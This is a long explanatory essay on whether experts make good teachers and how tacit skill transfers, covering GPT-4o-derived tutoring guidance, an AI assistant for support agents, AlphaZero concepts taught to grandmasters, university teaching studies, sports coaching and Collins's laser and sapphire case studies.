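Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, a language model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. It produced eight instructions, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking questions that lead the pupil to the mistake, and encouraging another attempt. They also had GPT-4o write two other versions, one without any exchanges and one based on the exchanges but limited to three steps.

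They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and randomly assigned them to one of the four sets of guidance or to none. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. Everyone saw three expert replies and then replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

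| Guidance the novices received | Average shortfall from the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any exchanges | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the exchanges, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with four experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the exchanges, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

The eight instructions narrowed the gap by 0.517 points more than the interview guidance did, and the novices who received the instructions scored about as well as the experts. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell, since the experts' replies seemed to contain something missing from their interviews.

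The details favour a more modest conclusion. The advantage over the interview guidance was almost entirely in caring, at 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness, about 0.2 points, could easily be due to chance. The second of the eight instructions tells the tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which anyone can do at once. About 60 per cent of replies in the group given these instructions opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent in the group whose guidance GPT-4o had written without seeing any exchanges. The interview guidance listed encouragement as only one of many options. Expert teachers almost certainly know that they encourage children, so the interviews probably recorded this knowledge, but in a form that novices could easily overlook.

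The three-step version supports this reading. GPT-4o wrote it from the same exchanges but included no step about encouragement, and it helped novices no more than the interviews did. So the advantage depended on how the guidance presented the experts' practice as well as on where it came from. Much of the interview guidance's weakness may have been poor fit to the learner, not the experts' lack of access to their own knowledge. Each group saw only one version of its guidance, so the experiment compares particular texts, and a better editor might have written more useful guidance from the same four interviews.

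The guidance GPT-4o wrote without any exchanges worked about as well for these novices as the experts' own guidance from the interviews, presumably because its training data included plenty of advice on teaching. This makes it harder to argue that the interviews captured much special expertise.

The scoring is another reason for caution. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies, and their average ratings correlated 0.79 with GPT-4o's for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the measure that matters most for learning. A second language model, Grok, produced similar results for the whole experiment. No pupil read the novices' replies, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have learned more mathematics from them.

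Another test gives some evidence that the exchanges contained specialised knowledge. When GPT-4o itself wrote replies following each kind of guidance, those based on general tips from two university teaching websites scored about as well overall as those based on the exchanges, but the exchange-based replies scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness. The researchers didn't try the general tips on human novices, who may not be able to use the same detail.

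### Suggestions based on the best support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studies a similar idea in a real workplace. A software company gave its customer support agents an assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. Its developers trained it on past conversations and used information about which agents performed best, so that it would favour the kind of reply associated with success. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

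The data covered 5,172 agents, who received the assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. This makes sense if the assistant was passing on the best agents' practices, since those agents had little to learn from it. The weaker agents also began to word their messages more like the stronger agents did.

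When the assistant broke down, as it sometimes did, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived. They seem to have learned some of the method, rather than just copying suggestions, by seeing examples of it in their own conversations, although nobody had stated it as a set of rules.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from the top agents' knowledge, because the assistant also wrote fluently and could point agents to the company's technical documents. To isolate the experts' contribution, the company would have needed a second assistant trained without information about who the top performers were. The top agents' habits were measurably linked to success, so the developers had more than reputation as a reason to copy them.

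### Teaching grandmasters from a chess program

An ambitious attempt to extract teachable knowledge from decisions used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that can't explain its moves. It learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its play that human players don't use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

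AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, z. For a given starting position, the researchers took the sequence of moves that the program preferred and compared it with sequences that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a set of weights v, as many of them zero as possible, such that at every step

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, as in the model of the admissions tutor. A set of weights that meets this condition stands for something the preferred line has more of than the rejected one. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers called each such set a concept. They could then find other positions in which the same weights distinguished good plans from bad ones, and use these as examples.

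Many of the concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if this version then did better on new examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because human games could be used to describe them at least as well as AlphaZero's games could.

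Each grandmaster first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, but was never told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
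| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying and 47 per cent afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated the bishop to that central square. The pawn move left the king weak enough that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position.

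The study had four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have realised after the first few solutions that the puzzles required strange moves, and looked harder for them. A comparison group that studied surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts in the final test could rule this out. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, although that is a reasonable standard given how strong the program is.

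If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without anyone putting them into words. The researchers described the concept behind the bishop puzzle as a mixture of exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of the pieces, which could apply to much good chess, and they admitted that this might not capture it fully. The weights are explicit, and a computer can test them on any position, but no player could use them during a game. The grandmasters could learn from examples because they already knew enough chess to see what might connect them. A beginner looking at the same positions would probably have seen only a bishop that went to one square and came back to another.

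## School, university and sports data on whether strong performers teach well

Universities usually choose professors for their research and then have them teach beginners, so university records cover far more experts and learners than any experiment. In the experiments with circuits and heart infections, chance determined which learners got an expert. But in a university, keen students may seek out a famous professor, and a department may keep a poor lecturer for decades because his research is good. Such selection can make experts look like better or worse teachers than they are.

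### Do productive researchers teach better?

*The Relation Between Research Productivity and Teaching Effectiveness* (Marsh and Hattie, 2002) mentions two good reasons to expect active researchers to teach well. They know about developments that haven't reached the textbooks, and they may convey some excitement when they discuss their own results.

An earlier meta-analysis, *The relationship between research and teaching* (Hattie and Marsh, 1996), pooled 58 studies containing 498 correlations between the two. The average correlation was 0.06. Squaring it gives the proportion of variation the two measures share, which is less than half of one per cent. Many academics refused to believe the result, and *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (Hattie and Marsh, 2004) quotes one who called the work "total twaddle and rubbish".

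They also point out that a correlation of zero means some people are good at both, some at one and some at neither, in about the proportions that chance would produce. It doesn't mean that good researchers teach badly. Marsh had suspected that talents for research and teaching go together, but that the two jobs compete for time and the effects cancel out. A follow-up with 182 academics at one university found little support for this idea. Those who spent more time on research did spend less on teaching, but people's ratings of their own ability in the two jobs were almost unrelated, and those who spent more time on teaching got no better ratings from students.

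All these people already had university posts, so comparing the more productive professors with the less productive ones is little help in judging how well either would teach compared with someone who knows much less of the subject. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, although being tall makes it much easier to become a professional.

### Why student ratings are a weak measure

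Much of this research measured teaching by asking students to rate it. To test whether ratings reflect learning, researchers compare sections of one course that have different instructors but take the same final exam. If students can recognise good teaching, the sections that rate their instructor highly should do better in the exam. An influential 1981 review by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between sections' ratings and their exam results.

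Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.23. Many of the studies compared fewer than ten sections. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to report implausibly strong correlations. When they allowed for this, the average fell to about 0.1. In the studies that also adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, it was close to zero.

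This greatly weakens the evidence from ratings on whether good researchers teach well. If ratings correlate only 0.1 with what students learn, even a perfect correlation between research skill and effective teaching would probably produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between research skill and ratings. Hattie and Marsh's near-zero average might therefore be due more to the flaws of ratings than to how well researchers teach.

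Students' results in later courses are a better measure, provided the students don't choose their teachers. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. All sections of introductory calculus took the same exams, and the staff divided the marking by question, so instructors couldn't mark their own students more generously. All students then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics and engineering, even if they had a bad experience in calculus.

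Students of senior professors did worse in calculus than students of lecturers, who were typically younger officers with a master's degree, but better in the later courses. Both differences were about 0.7 of a standard deviation in instructor effectiveness. Instructors vary little in their effect, however, and one who was a standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations. The senior professors' advantage in later courses was therefore three or four hundredths of a standard deviation in students' results.

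The wiring experiment by Hinds and colleagues produced much the same pattern: learners taught by experts did better only on a new task. At the academy, instructors saw the calculus exam in advance, and the junior ones may have spent more class time on the material it would cover. Senior professors also had more teaching experience and were more likely to have a doctorate, so their students' later success may be due as much to the professors' practice at teaching as to their knowledge of mathematics.

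Students gave higher ratings to instructors whose sections did well in calculus, and lower ratings to those whose students did well afterwards. The instructor who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best ratings. Earnings matter to students as well as exam results. *The academic and labor market returns of university professors*, which uses the random allocation of students at Bocconi University in Italy, reports only a mild correlation between how much professors improved grades and how much they improved later earnings.

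### Tenured professors and lecturers at Northwestern

Research universities award tenure, a permanent academic post, largely for research. Staff on the tenure track are working towards it, while lecturers off the track have renewable contracts and mostly teach. *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?* (Figlio, Schapiro and Soter, 2013) compared how much students learned from the two groups at Northwestern University, a selective research university. It used the records of all 15,662 students who entered between 2001 and 2008, and looked at the courses they took in their first term, when they knew little about the teachers.

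The researchers asked whether a student went on to take another course in the same subject and, if so, what grade the student got. Their main model was

next grade = student effect + next-class effect + β × L + error

L is 1 if a lecturer taught the first course and 0 if a tenured or tenure-track faculty member did, so β is the advantage of having had a lecturer.

The other two terms are fixed effects, which remove differences that have nothing to do with the first teacher. Suppose Anna takes her first economics course with a lecturer and her first politics course with a tenured professor. The student effect compares her later grade in economics with her later grade in politics, so it doesn't matter whether she is a stronger student than her classmates. But the next economics course might be easier than the next politics course. The next-class effect accounts for this by comparing Anna with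 students in the same later class who had a different type of teacher in their first course.

| Comparison | Lecturers' effect on the chance of taking another course | Lecturers' effect on the next grade (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed effects | +7.7 percentage points | +0.19 |
| Within the same student | +7.3 percentage points | +0.12 |
| Within the same student and the same later class | Cannot be estimated | +0.06 |

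Two-thirds of the original difference in grades disappears once the comparison is fair to both groups, which shows how much selection can matter. The remaining advantage is equivalent to roughly one student in six getting the next grade up, such as an A− instead of a B+. This may be a slight underestimate, because lecturers also persuaded more students to continue, and some of those were probably weaker students who lowered the average.

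The most promising students, as judged by the admissions office, did about equally well with either type of teacher. Everyone else gained from having a lecturer. The least prepared students in the subjects with the toughest grading gained the most, 0.175 of a grade point, which is enough to move about half of them up a grade. This pattern fits the idea that professors misjudge how much beginners know, since well-prepared students can fill in the missing steps themselves. But Figlio and colleagues didn't observe any teaching, and lecturers may simply have given struggling students more time.

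The fixed effects can't remove every kind of selection. If Anna chose the lecturer's course because she already liked economics, her later success in it might have nothing to do with the lecturer. Figlio and colleagues checked for this by looking at courses that only one type of teacher taught, so students couldn't choose between types. The results were similar in the comparison within students.

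### Tenure and expertise

These results don't show that experts make worse teachers, because tenure status is a poor measure of expertise. A lecturer may have a doctorate and know the material of a first-year course as well as any professor. The two groups differ more clearly in why the university hires and keeps them. Northwestern keeps lecturers to teach, and almost all of those in the data had a long-term relationship with the university. Professors, by contrast, can keep their jobs on the strength of their research.

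The distribution of teaching quality suggests that this difference in selection explains much of the gap. In the published version of the study, *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?*, Figlio, Schapiro and Soter (2015) attribute the overall result to the bottom quarter of tenured and tenure-track staff, whose students learned less than those of lecturers. Figlio and Schapiro (2017) add in *Are great teachers poor scholars?* that very few lecturers taught extremely badly, presumably because departments don't renew the contracts of those who do.

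Dismissing weak lecturers can make the remaining ones better teachers than professors on average, even if expertise has no effect on teaching. Suppose teaching quality follows the same bell curve among new lecturers and new professors. If the university then dismisses the worst fifth of the lecturers and keeps all the professors, the remaining lecturers will teach better than the professors by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If Northwestern's gap arose this way, replacing professors with lecturers would improve teaching only as long as the university kept dismissing the worst lecturers.

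Figlio and Schapiro also compared research and teaching directly, instead of using tenure status as a measure of expertise. They studied 170 tenured professors who had each taught at least 20 first-term students. They measured teaching by how well the students did in later courses and by how many took up the subject after planning to study something else. The two teaching measures were unrelated. They measured research by how often other scholars cited a professor's work, compared with colleagues in the same department, and by whether a university committee had honoured the professor for research.

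None of the four comparisons showed a relationship. For example, professors at the 75th percentile for students' later grades were only about one percentage point less likely to have received a research honour than those at the 25th. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference, calculated from Figlio and Schapiro's standard error, runs from about 15 points less likely to 12 points more likely. The data therefore rule out a strong link in either direction but not a moderate one, so Figlio and Schapiro overstate their result when they call their estimates "precise zeroes". The data also come from a single university, where 57 per cent of the professors in the sample had received a research honour.

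### Does time spent on research harm teaching?

A larger study of more ordinary universities did conclude that lecturers' research reduced what their students learned. In *The effect of faculty research on student learning in college*, Loyalka, Shi and colleagues (2022) surveyed and tested science and technology students in China, India and Russia. Times Higher Education's *More time on research means lower scores for students* (2022) reports that more than 4,700 students took a 40-minute test of mathematics and science, and that scores fell with each additional paper their lecturers had published in the previous three years.

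*The Effect of Faculty Research on Student Achievement*, an earlier version of the study by Loyalka, Shi and colleagues, describes the method for 1,382 students in China and Russia. Like the Northwestern study, it compared each student's results with the same student's results in another subject. It tested whether students whose physics lecturers published more than their mathematics lecturers did worse in physics than in mathematics. They did slightly worse. An increase of one standard deviation in publications, about three a year, lowered scores by 0.073 standard deviations. The comparison removes the effect of a student's general ability and motivation. The researchers also adjusted for the lecturers' experience and education, and for how strong each department's new students were in the two subjects. Lecturers could still differ in some other way that affects both publishing and teaching.

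Counting recent papers measures how busy someone is with research as well as how good they are at it. Igor Chirikov, one of the researchers, told Times Higher Education that lecturers with more research to do probably have less time to update their teaching or help students who fall behind, although the study didn't test this. If he is right, the same lecturers might teach well with a lighter workload. In *Teaching quality and academic research*, Rodríguez and Rubio (2016), a Spanish team, looked at the quality of publications and got the opposite result. They judged professors by their students' later performance and found a mild positive link between teaching quality and papers in top journals. Perhaps publishing a lot takes time away from students, and the quality of someone's papers is a better sign of how well they understand the subject. This is only a guess, because the two studies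 differ in many other ways.

More recent work has not settled the question. Kye, Sato and Denaro (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of STEM Faculty Productivity*, examined 553 scientists and engineers at one campus of the University of California, but measured teaching by the number of courses and students each person taught, not by what the students learned. Warnick, Light and Yim (2025), in *Instructor Value-Added in Post-Secondary Education*, developed a way to estimate instructors' effects at any university by comparing students who took similar courses in the past and are now in the same course with different instructors. This method may be more useful in the long run because, if it works as intended, researchers will no longer depend on a few unusual places such as the Air Force Academy.

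### Knowing mathematics and knowing how pupils learn it

Professors all know far more than a first-year course requires, so differences in their knowledge may not matter much. Schoolteachers vary more in how well they know their subject. In *Those Who Understand* (1986), the educational psychologist Lee Shulman argued that besides knowing the subject, they need what he called pedagogical content knowledge, which experts in the subject usually lack. It includes the examples and explanations that make a particular topic clear, what makes it hard, and the mistaken ideas that pupils bring to it.

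For example, a mathematician can prove that (−1) × (−1) = 1, but the proof may not help a 13-year-old who finds the result absurd. A teacher might instead write 2 × (−1) = −2, then 1 × (−1) = −1, then 0 × (−1) = 0, and ask what comes next. The answers go up by one each time, so (−1) × (−1) should be 1. To choose this explanation, the teacher has to know that pupils trust number patterns before they trust algebraic proofs. The trainee teachers who expected equations to be easier than stories had studied plenty of mathematics but lacked this kind of knowledge about pupils.

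Pedagogical content knowledge is different from general teaching skill. A teacher who can keep a class quiet and ask good questions about history may not know why pupils struggle with negative numbers.

In a 2010 study, Jürgen Baumert and colleagues examined whether the distinction between knowing mathematics and knowing how to teach it (pedagogical content knowledge) matters for learning. They gave 181 German mathematics teachers a separate test of each. On the mathematics test, for example, teachers had to say whether 0.999… equals 1, and why. On the other, they had to give as many ways as they could to explain to a pupil why (−1) × (−1) = 1. The researchers then followed the teachers' classes, with more than 4,000 pupils, through the tenth grade.

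Classes whose teachers had more pedagogical content knowledge made more progress. These teachers set tasks that required more thought, and their pupils reported more support when they had difficulties. These two differences seem to account for the gains. Teachers' knowledge of mathematics was a weaker predictor of progress. Teachers who knew more mathematics were more likely to set work at the right level for the curriculum, but they did not set more thought-provoking tasks or provide better support.

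Yet teachers' knowledge of mathematics and their knowledge of how to teach it (pedagogical content knowledge) were strongly related, with a correlation of about 0.8. Teachers who were weak in mathematics rarely had many good explanations to offer, since it is hard to explain a method in several ways without understanding why it works. Baumert and colleagues concluded that subject knowledge makes pedagogical content knowledge possible but does not replace it. The strong correlation also makes it hard to separate the effects of the two statistically.

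Selection is a problem here too. Germany sends its academically strongest pupils to a separate type of school, the Gymnasium, whose teachers study much more mathematics at university. In a simple comparison, the pupils' ability would look like the result of better teaching. Baumert and colleagues adjusted for the type of school and for pupils' earlier results, but nobody assigned teachers to classes at random, and the best teachers may have got the most cooperative classes.

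Johannes Metzler and Ludger Woessmann avoided much of this problem in a 2012 study of sixth-grade pupils in Peru, many of whom had the same teacher for mathematics and reading. The teachers had taken tests in both subjects. If a teacher was better at mathematics than at reading, the pupils tended to be too. The general talent of the teacher or the pupils could not explain this, because it was the same in both subjects. An increase of one standard deviation in a teacher's knowledge of mathematics raised pupils' results in the subject by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect in reading was smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

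This is good evidence that a teacher's own skill in mathematics helps pupils, at least where some teachers have not mastered the material. The benefit probably levels off. David Monk found in 1994 that American pupils learned more from teachers who had taken more university mathematics courses, but that courses beyond about the fifth made little difference. A school choosing between two applicants should therefore worry if one struggles with the syllabus. If both know it well, the school would learn more by asking them to explain a pupil's mistake than by comparing their degrees.

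### Star players as coaches

In professional sport, the evidence is more favourable to top performers. For *Why do leaders matter?* (2011), Amanda Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald studied about 15,000 games in the National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's top league. They found that teams won more often under coaches who had been outstanding players about 20 years earlier. Teams whose coach had a long career as a star placed roughly six positions higher, in a table of 29, than teams whose coach had never played in the league. The pattern held after they accounted for spending on players and lasting differences between teams, and the improvement appeared within a new coach's first year.

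However, coaches do much more than teach. Former stars may choose better tactics, command more respect or attract better players, none of which requires explaining their own technique. Their players are also among the best in the world and can probably understand advice that would confuse a beginner.

A 2011 study of English football by Sue Bridgewater, Kahn and Goodall offers some evidence that teaching is part of the explanation. They reported that Premier League managers who had played at a higher level helped less talented teams more than talented ones. This would make sense if the managers were passing on skills, since weaker players have more to learn. But even the weakest Premier League players are highly skilled, so the result doesn't show that former stars teach novices well.

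A study of German football's top division contradicts the NBA result. Gerd Muehlheusser and colleagues used managers' frequent moves between clubs to estimate how much each manager contributed. They found that teams did worse on average under former professional players than under managers who had never played professionally.

Hiring could produce such a result even if playing well does not harm coaching. Suppose clubs give each candidate up to 10 points for fame and 10 for coaching ability, and hire anyone who scores at least 12 in total. A former star with 9 points for fame needs only 3 for coaching, while an unknown with 2 points for fame needs 10. Among the people hired, the unknowns will be much better coaches on average, even if fame and coaching ability are unrelated among all the candidates.

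The same reasoning makes the NBA result harder to dismiss. If less successful players have to be exceptional coaches to get a job there, they should have done better than the former stars, but they did worse. Selection could still favour the stars, because a famous candidate can turn down a team that is about to decline and wait for one that is about to improve. Allowing for lasting differences between teams doesn't remove this advantage. Researchers could better judge how well former stars teach by following them and less successful players from their first jobs with junior teams, before clubs keep the good coaches and dismiss the rest.

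## Case studies of skills that written instructions failed to pass on

Researchers have followed single skills as they passed, or failed to pass, from one group to another, to find which details struggling learners were missing. Records of thousands of students can't show this, though they can show which teachers get better results. In the two best-known case studies, Harry Collins followed physicists trying to repeat one another's work. They were experts who could follow the equations, so their failures are hard to blame on a lack of background.

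### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure an electric current tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians prevented this by sending the current across the laser rather than along it, in pulses too short for a spark to form. Someone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

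In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Several groups had tried to build it from articles and reports alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that copied the laser had all learned from one with a working model, through visits, phone calls or an exchange of staff. Even then, the first attempt often failed and led to more visits. Twice, scientists tried to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and they failed too. Collins later showed that an outsider can learn to talk like a specialist, but such talk was not enough to pass on this skill.

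Collins describes one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, which stores the charge for the pulse, connected to the top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram naturally put this heavy component on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built a frame as well. The difference matters because of inductance, a circuit's resistance to changes in current. When the pulse begins,

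rate at which the current rises = voltage / inductance

This laser needs a very fast pulse, but a longer lead has more inductance, which makes the current rise more slowly. An instruction to keep this lead short would have prevented the error, but the physicists who wrote the articles didn't realise that readers needed it.

Contact with experts could also mislead. One laboratory gave others the equations for the electrodes' curved shape and the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. One British group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, so extreme precision was unnecessary. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

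Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later concluded that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that they could have put it into words.

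The study may also have missed a laboratory that succeeded using only the literature. Collins found laboratories by asking each one to name others, which is a poor way to find people working alone. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. These searches found no new laboratories. But they found only three, four and one, respectively, of the seven he already knew about, so they could easily have missed another.

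The literature was also an unfair test of what writing can do, since the early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American group was using it to build a laser, and had begun by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

### Measuring how long a sapphire rings

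The second study concerns a measurement. A sapphire crystal rings when something sets it vibrating, and its quality factor, Q, is higher the longer it rings. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the time the vibration takes to fall to half its size is roughly

time in seconds = 0.22 × Q / f

Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, a measure of how slowly vibrations die away, because these would add less noise to the signal. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal with a Q of 400 million takes about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude, and one with a Q of 50 million takes less than 5.

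*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that a team at Moscow State University had been measuring Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire for about 20 years. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match these results but got no higher than about 50 million. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian results, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals.

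In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't achieve a high Q in either place. After Checkhov left, the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had given them, but reached a Q of only 20 million. Checkhov then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another, and after a further week they measured a Q of more than 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result.

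Most of the skill is in losing as little energy as possible. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any rubbing between crystal, thread and clamp shortens the ringing. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine Chinese silk. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin worked better than others', so the Glasgow group began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

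Some of what they learned from Checkhov would have been easy to write down, and some would not:

| What the Glasgow group learned | Could the Moscow team have written it down? |
|---|---|
| Use a very short thread | Yes. A diagram in their 1985 book showed one, but readers could take it for a rough sketch |
| Pump out less air for trial runs, which halves the waiting time | Yes, in a sentence |
| Put fat on the thread | They had. The same book recommends pork fat |
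| How much fat to use | They had no words for the right amount |
| How carefully to adjust the clamp | They could state the principle, but not the degree of care |
| Keep making tiny changes for days before accepting a low result | Partly, by reporting how many attempts it usually takes |

A Glasgow physicist could judge how much fat was on the thread from the band it left on the crystal. Too much fat made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Nobody seems to have been able to state the right amount, perhaps because nobody had looked for a way to measure it. Weighing the thread before and after greasing might have given a number that others could use. People's ability to explain a skill therefore depends partly on the instruments and vocabulary they have at the time.

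To address the last row of the table, Collins proposes that scientists publish how long a measurement first took them and how many attempts it still takes. In his invented example, a team needed 165 attempts over 17 months for its first success and now needs about seven. With this information, a reader who has failed ten times would know whether to continue. The visits had a similar effect, because they convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were genuine and worth more effort, even though the group's members had never seen a high Q themselves.

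The poor crystal makes it hard to say how much of the final success came from Checkhov's technique. But a member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so some of the technique had evidently passed to Glasgow. Personal contact may not have been essential, however, because in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

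Sometimes even experts don't know what makes their process work. The blog Nintil compares the sapphire case with Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear weapons. When engineers tried to make Fogbank again decades later, they had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on it, but it still took years and millions of dollars. The original process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew about, so better interviews could not have revealed it.

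### The baker and the bread machine

Management writers often cite a more optimistic case. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe how the Japanese company Matsushita developed a home bread machine. According to Gourlay's *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, the first prototype did not make tasty bread, and a master baker couldn't tell the engineers what was wrong. A member of the team became his apprentice and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. The team then built a machine that kneaded properly, and Nonaka and Takeuchi present the case as tacit knowledge made explicit.

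In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested the claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the steps. They found that the machine copied only a few of the baker's actions and that people supplied the rest. According to a table in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010), the machine takes over mixing and kneading, shaping, and baking. The user still chooses the recipe, copes with different brands of flour, measures the ingredients and sets the program.

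The manufacturer also changed some steps so that they needed less skill. A baker measures by eye and may add a little more salt to suit a particular taste, while the machine's user fills a cup and levels it off. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a "social prosthesis", a device that can take a person's place because the people around it make up for what it lacks. Collins asks readers to imagine dropping one by parachute to people in the Amazon who have never seen such a machine. They would be unable to make bread with it, even though it supposedly captures the baker's skill.

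Nonaka and Takeuchi mistakenly treated one movement, kneading, as if it were the baker's skill. They could answer that they were interested in the kneading, and Collins accepts that engineers can, with enough effort, learn what they need from a baker to mechanise it. Gourlay adds that British bakeries were already kneading large quantities of dough by machine in the 1940s. In his view, Matsushita's engineers replaced the baker's problem with one a machine could solve, much as people learned to fly only after they stopped imitating birds.

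It isn't even certain that the twist improved the bread. Gourlay argues that taste depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, so one of the many other changes to the prototype may have solved the problem. Kneading does affect texture, though, and people who call bread tasty may partly mean its texture. A blind tasting of loaves made with and without the twist, but otherwise the same way, would test whether it mattered. Without such a test, the story shows that an apprentice noticed something the baker hadn't mentioned, but not that it made the baker's bread good.

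### What demonstration and apprenticeship add

When an expert and a learner look at the same thing, the expert can point to a feature that has no name, such as the right band of grease. They also notice things that neither would have thought to mention. For example, the Glasgow group had been pumping air out for two and a half hours before every run, and no author would have thought to warn them against it.

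An expert who is present can also correct the learner's own attempts. The leader of the Glasgow group recalled that Checkhov would warn them that a change would make the result worse, and it did. In Commoncog's *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice*, the author describes repeatedly asking a colleague how he designed programs so well. Each rule the colleague stated came with exceptions, and the author concluded that it was better to design something himself and ask for feedback. The colleague could then correct the author's actual mistakes instead of having to predict what he would misunderstand.

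Apprentices also see many cases, including the tedious ones that an author would leave out. During the 1999 visit, the physicists spent 90 hours in the laboratory in just over a week. The Glasgow group had tended to believe a low Q if they measured it several times in a morning. They learned to doubt it by watching Checkhov keep measuring for days.

Gourlay points out that people often learn skills with no expert present, so much of the benefit may come from practice instead of the expert. He suggests that an expert may help mainly by limiting what the novice tries, or by providing an example to imitate. Commoncog recommends copying a master "blindly" until the principles become clear, but an apprentice who does this will copy the master's useless habits, such as insisting on needlessly precise electrodes, along with the useful ones.

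### Recorded experts or an explicit curriculum

Few people can spend a week in a laboratory with the best person in their field. Nintil therefore proposes large libraries of recorded expert work, with enough context for learners to understand what they are seeing. Someone might learn to tell when a steak is done by watching many videos, even if the cook can't describe the signs. The method needs something visible to record, so a video of a person meditating would teach very little. Nintil presents the proposal as a hypothesis with indirect support and calls for experiments. Commoncog accepts that experts' tacit knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but considers this so difficult that ambitious people should learn by emulation instead of waiting for it.

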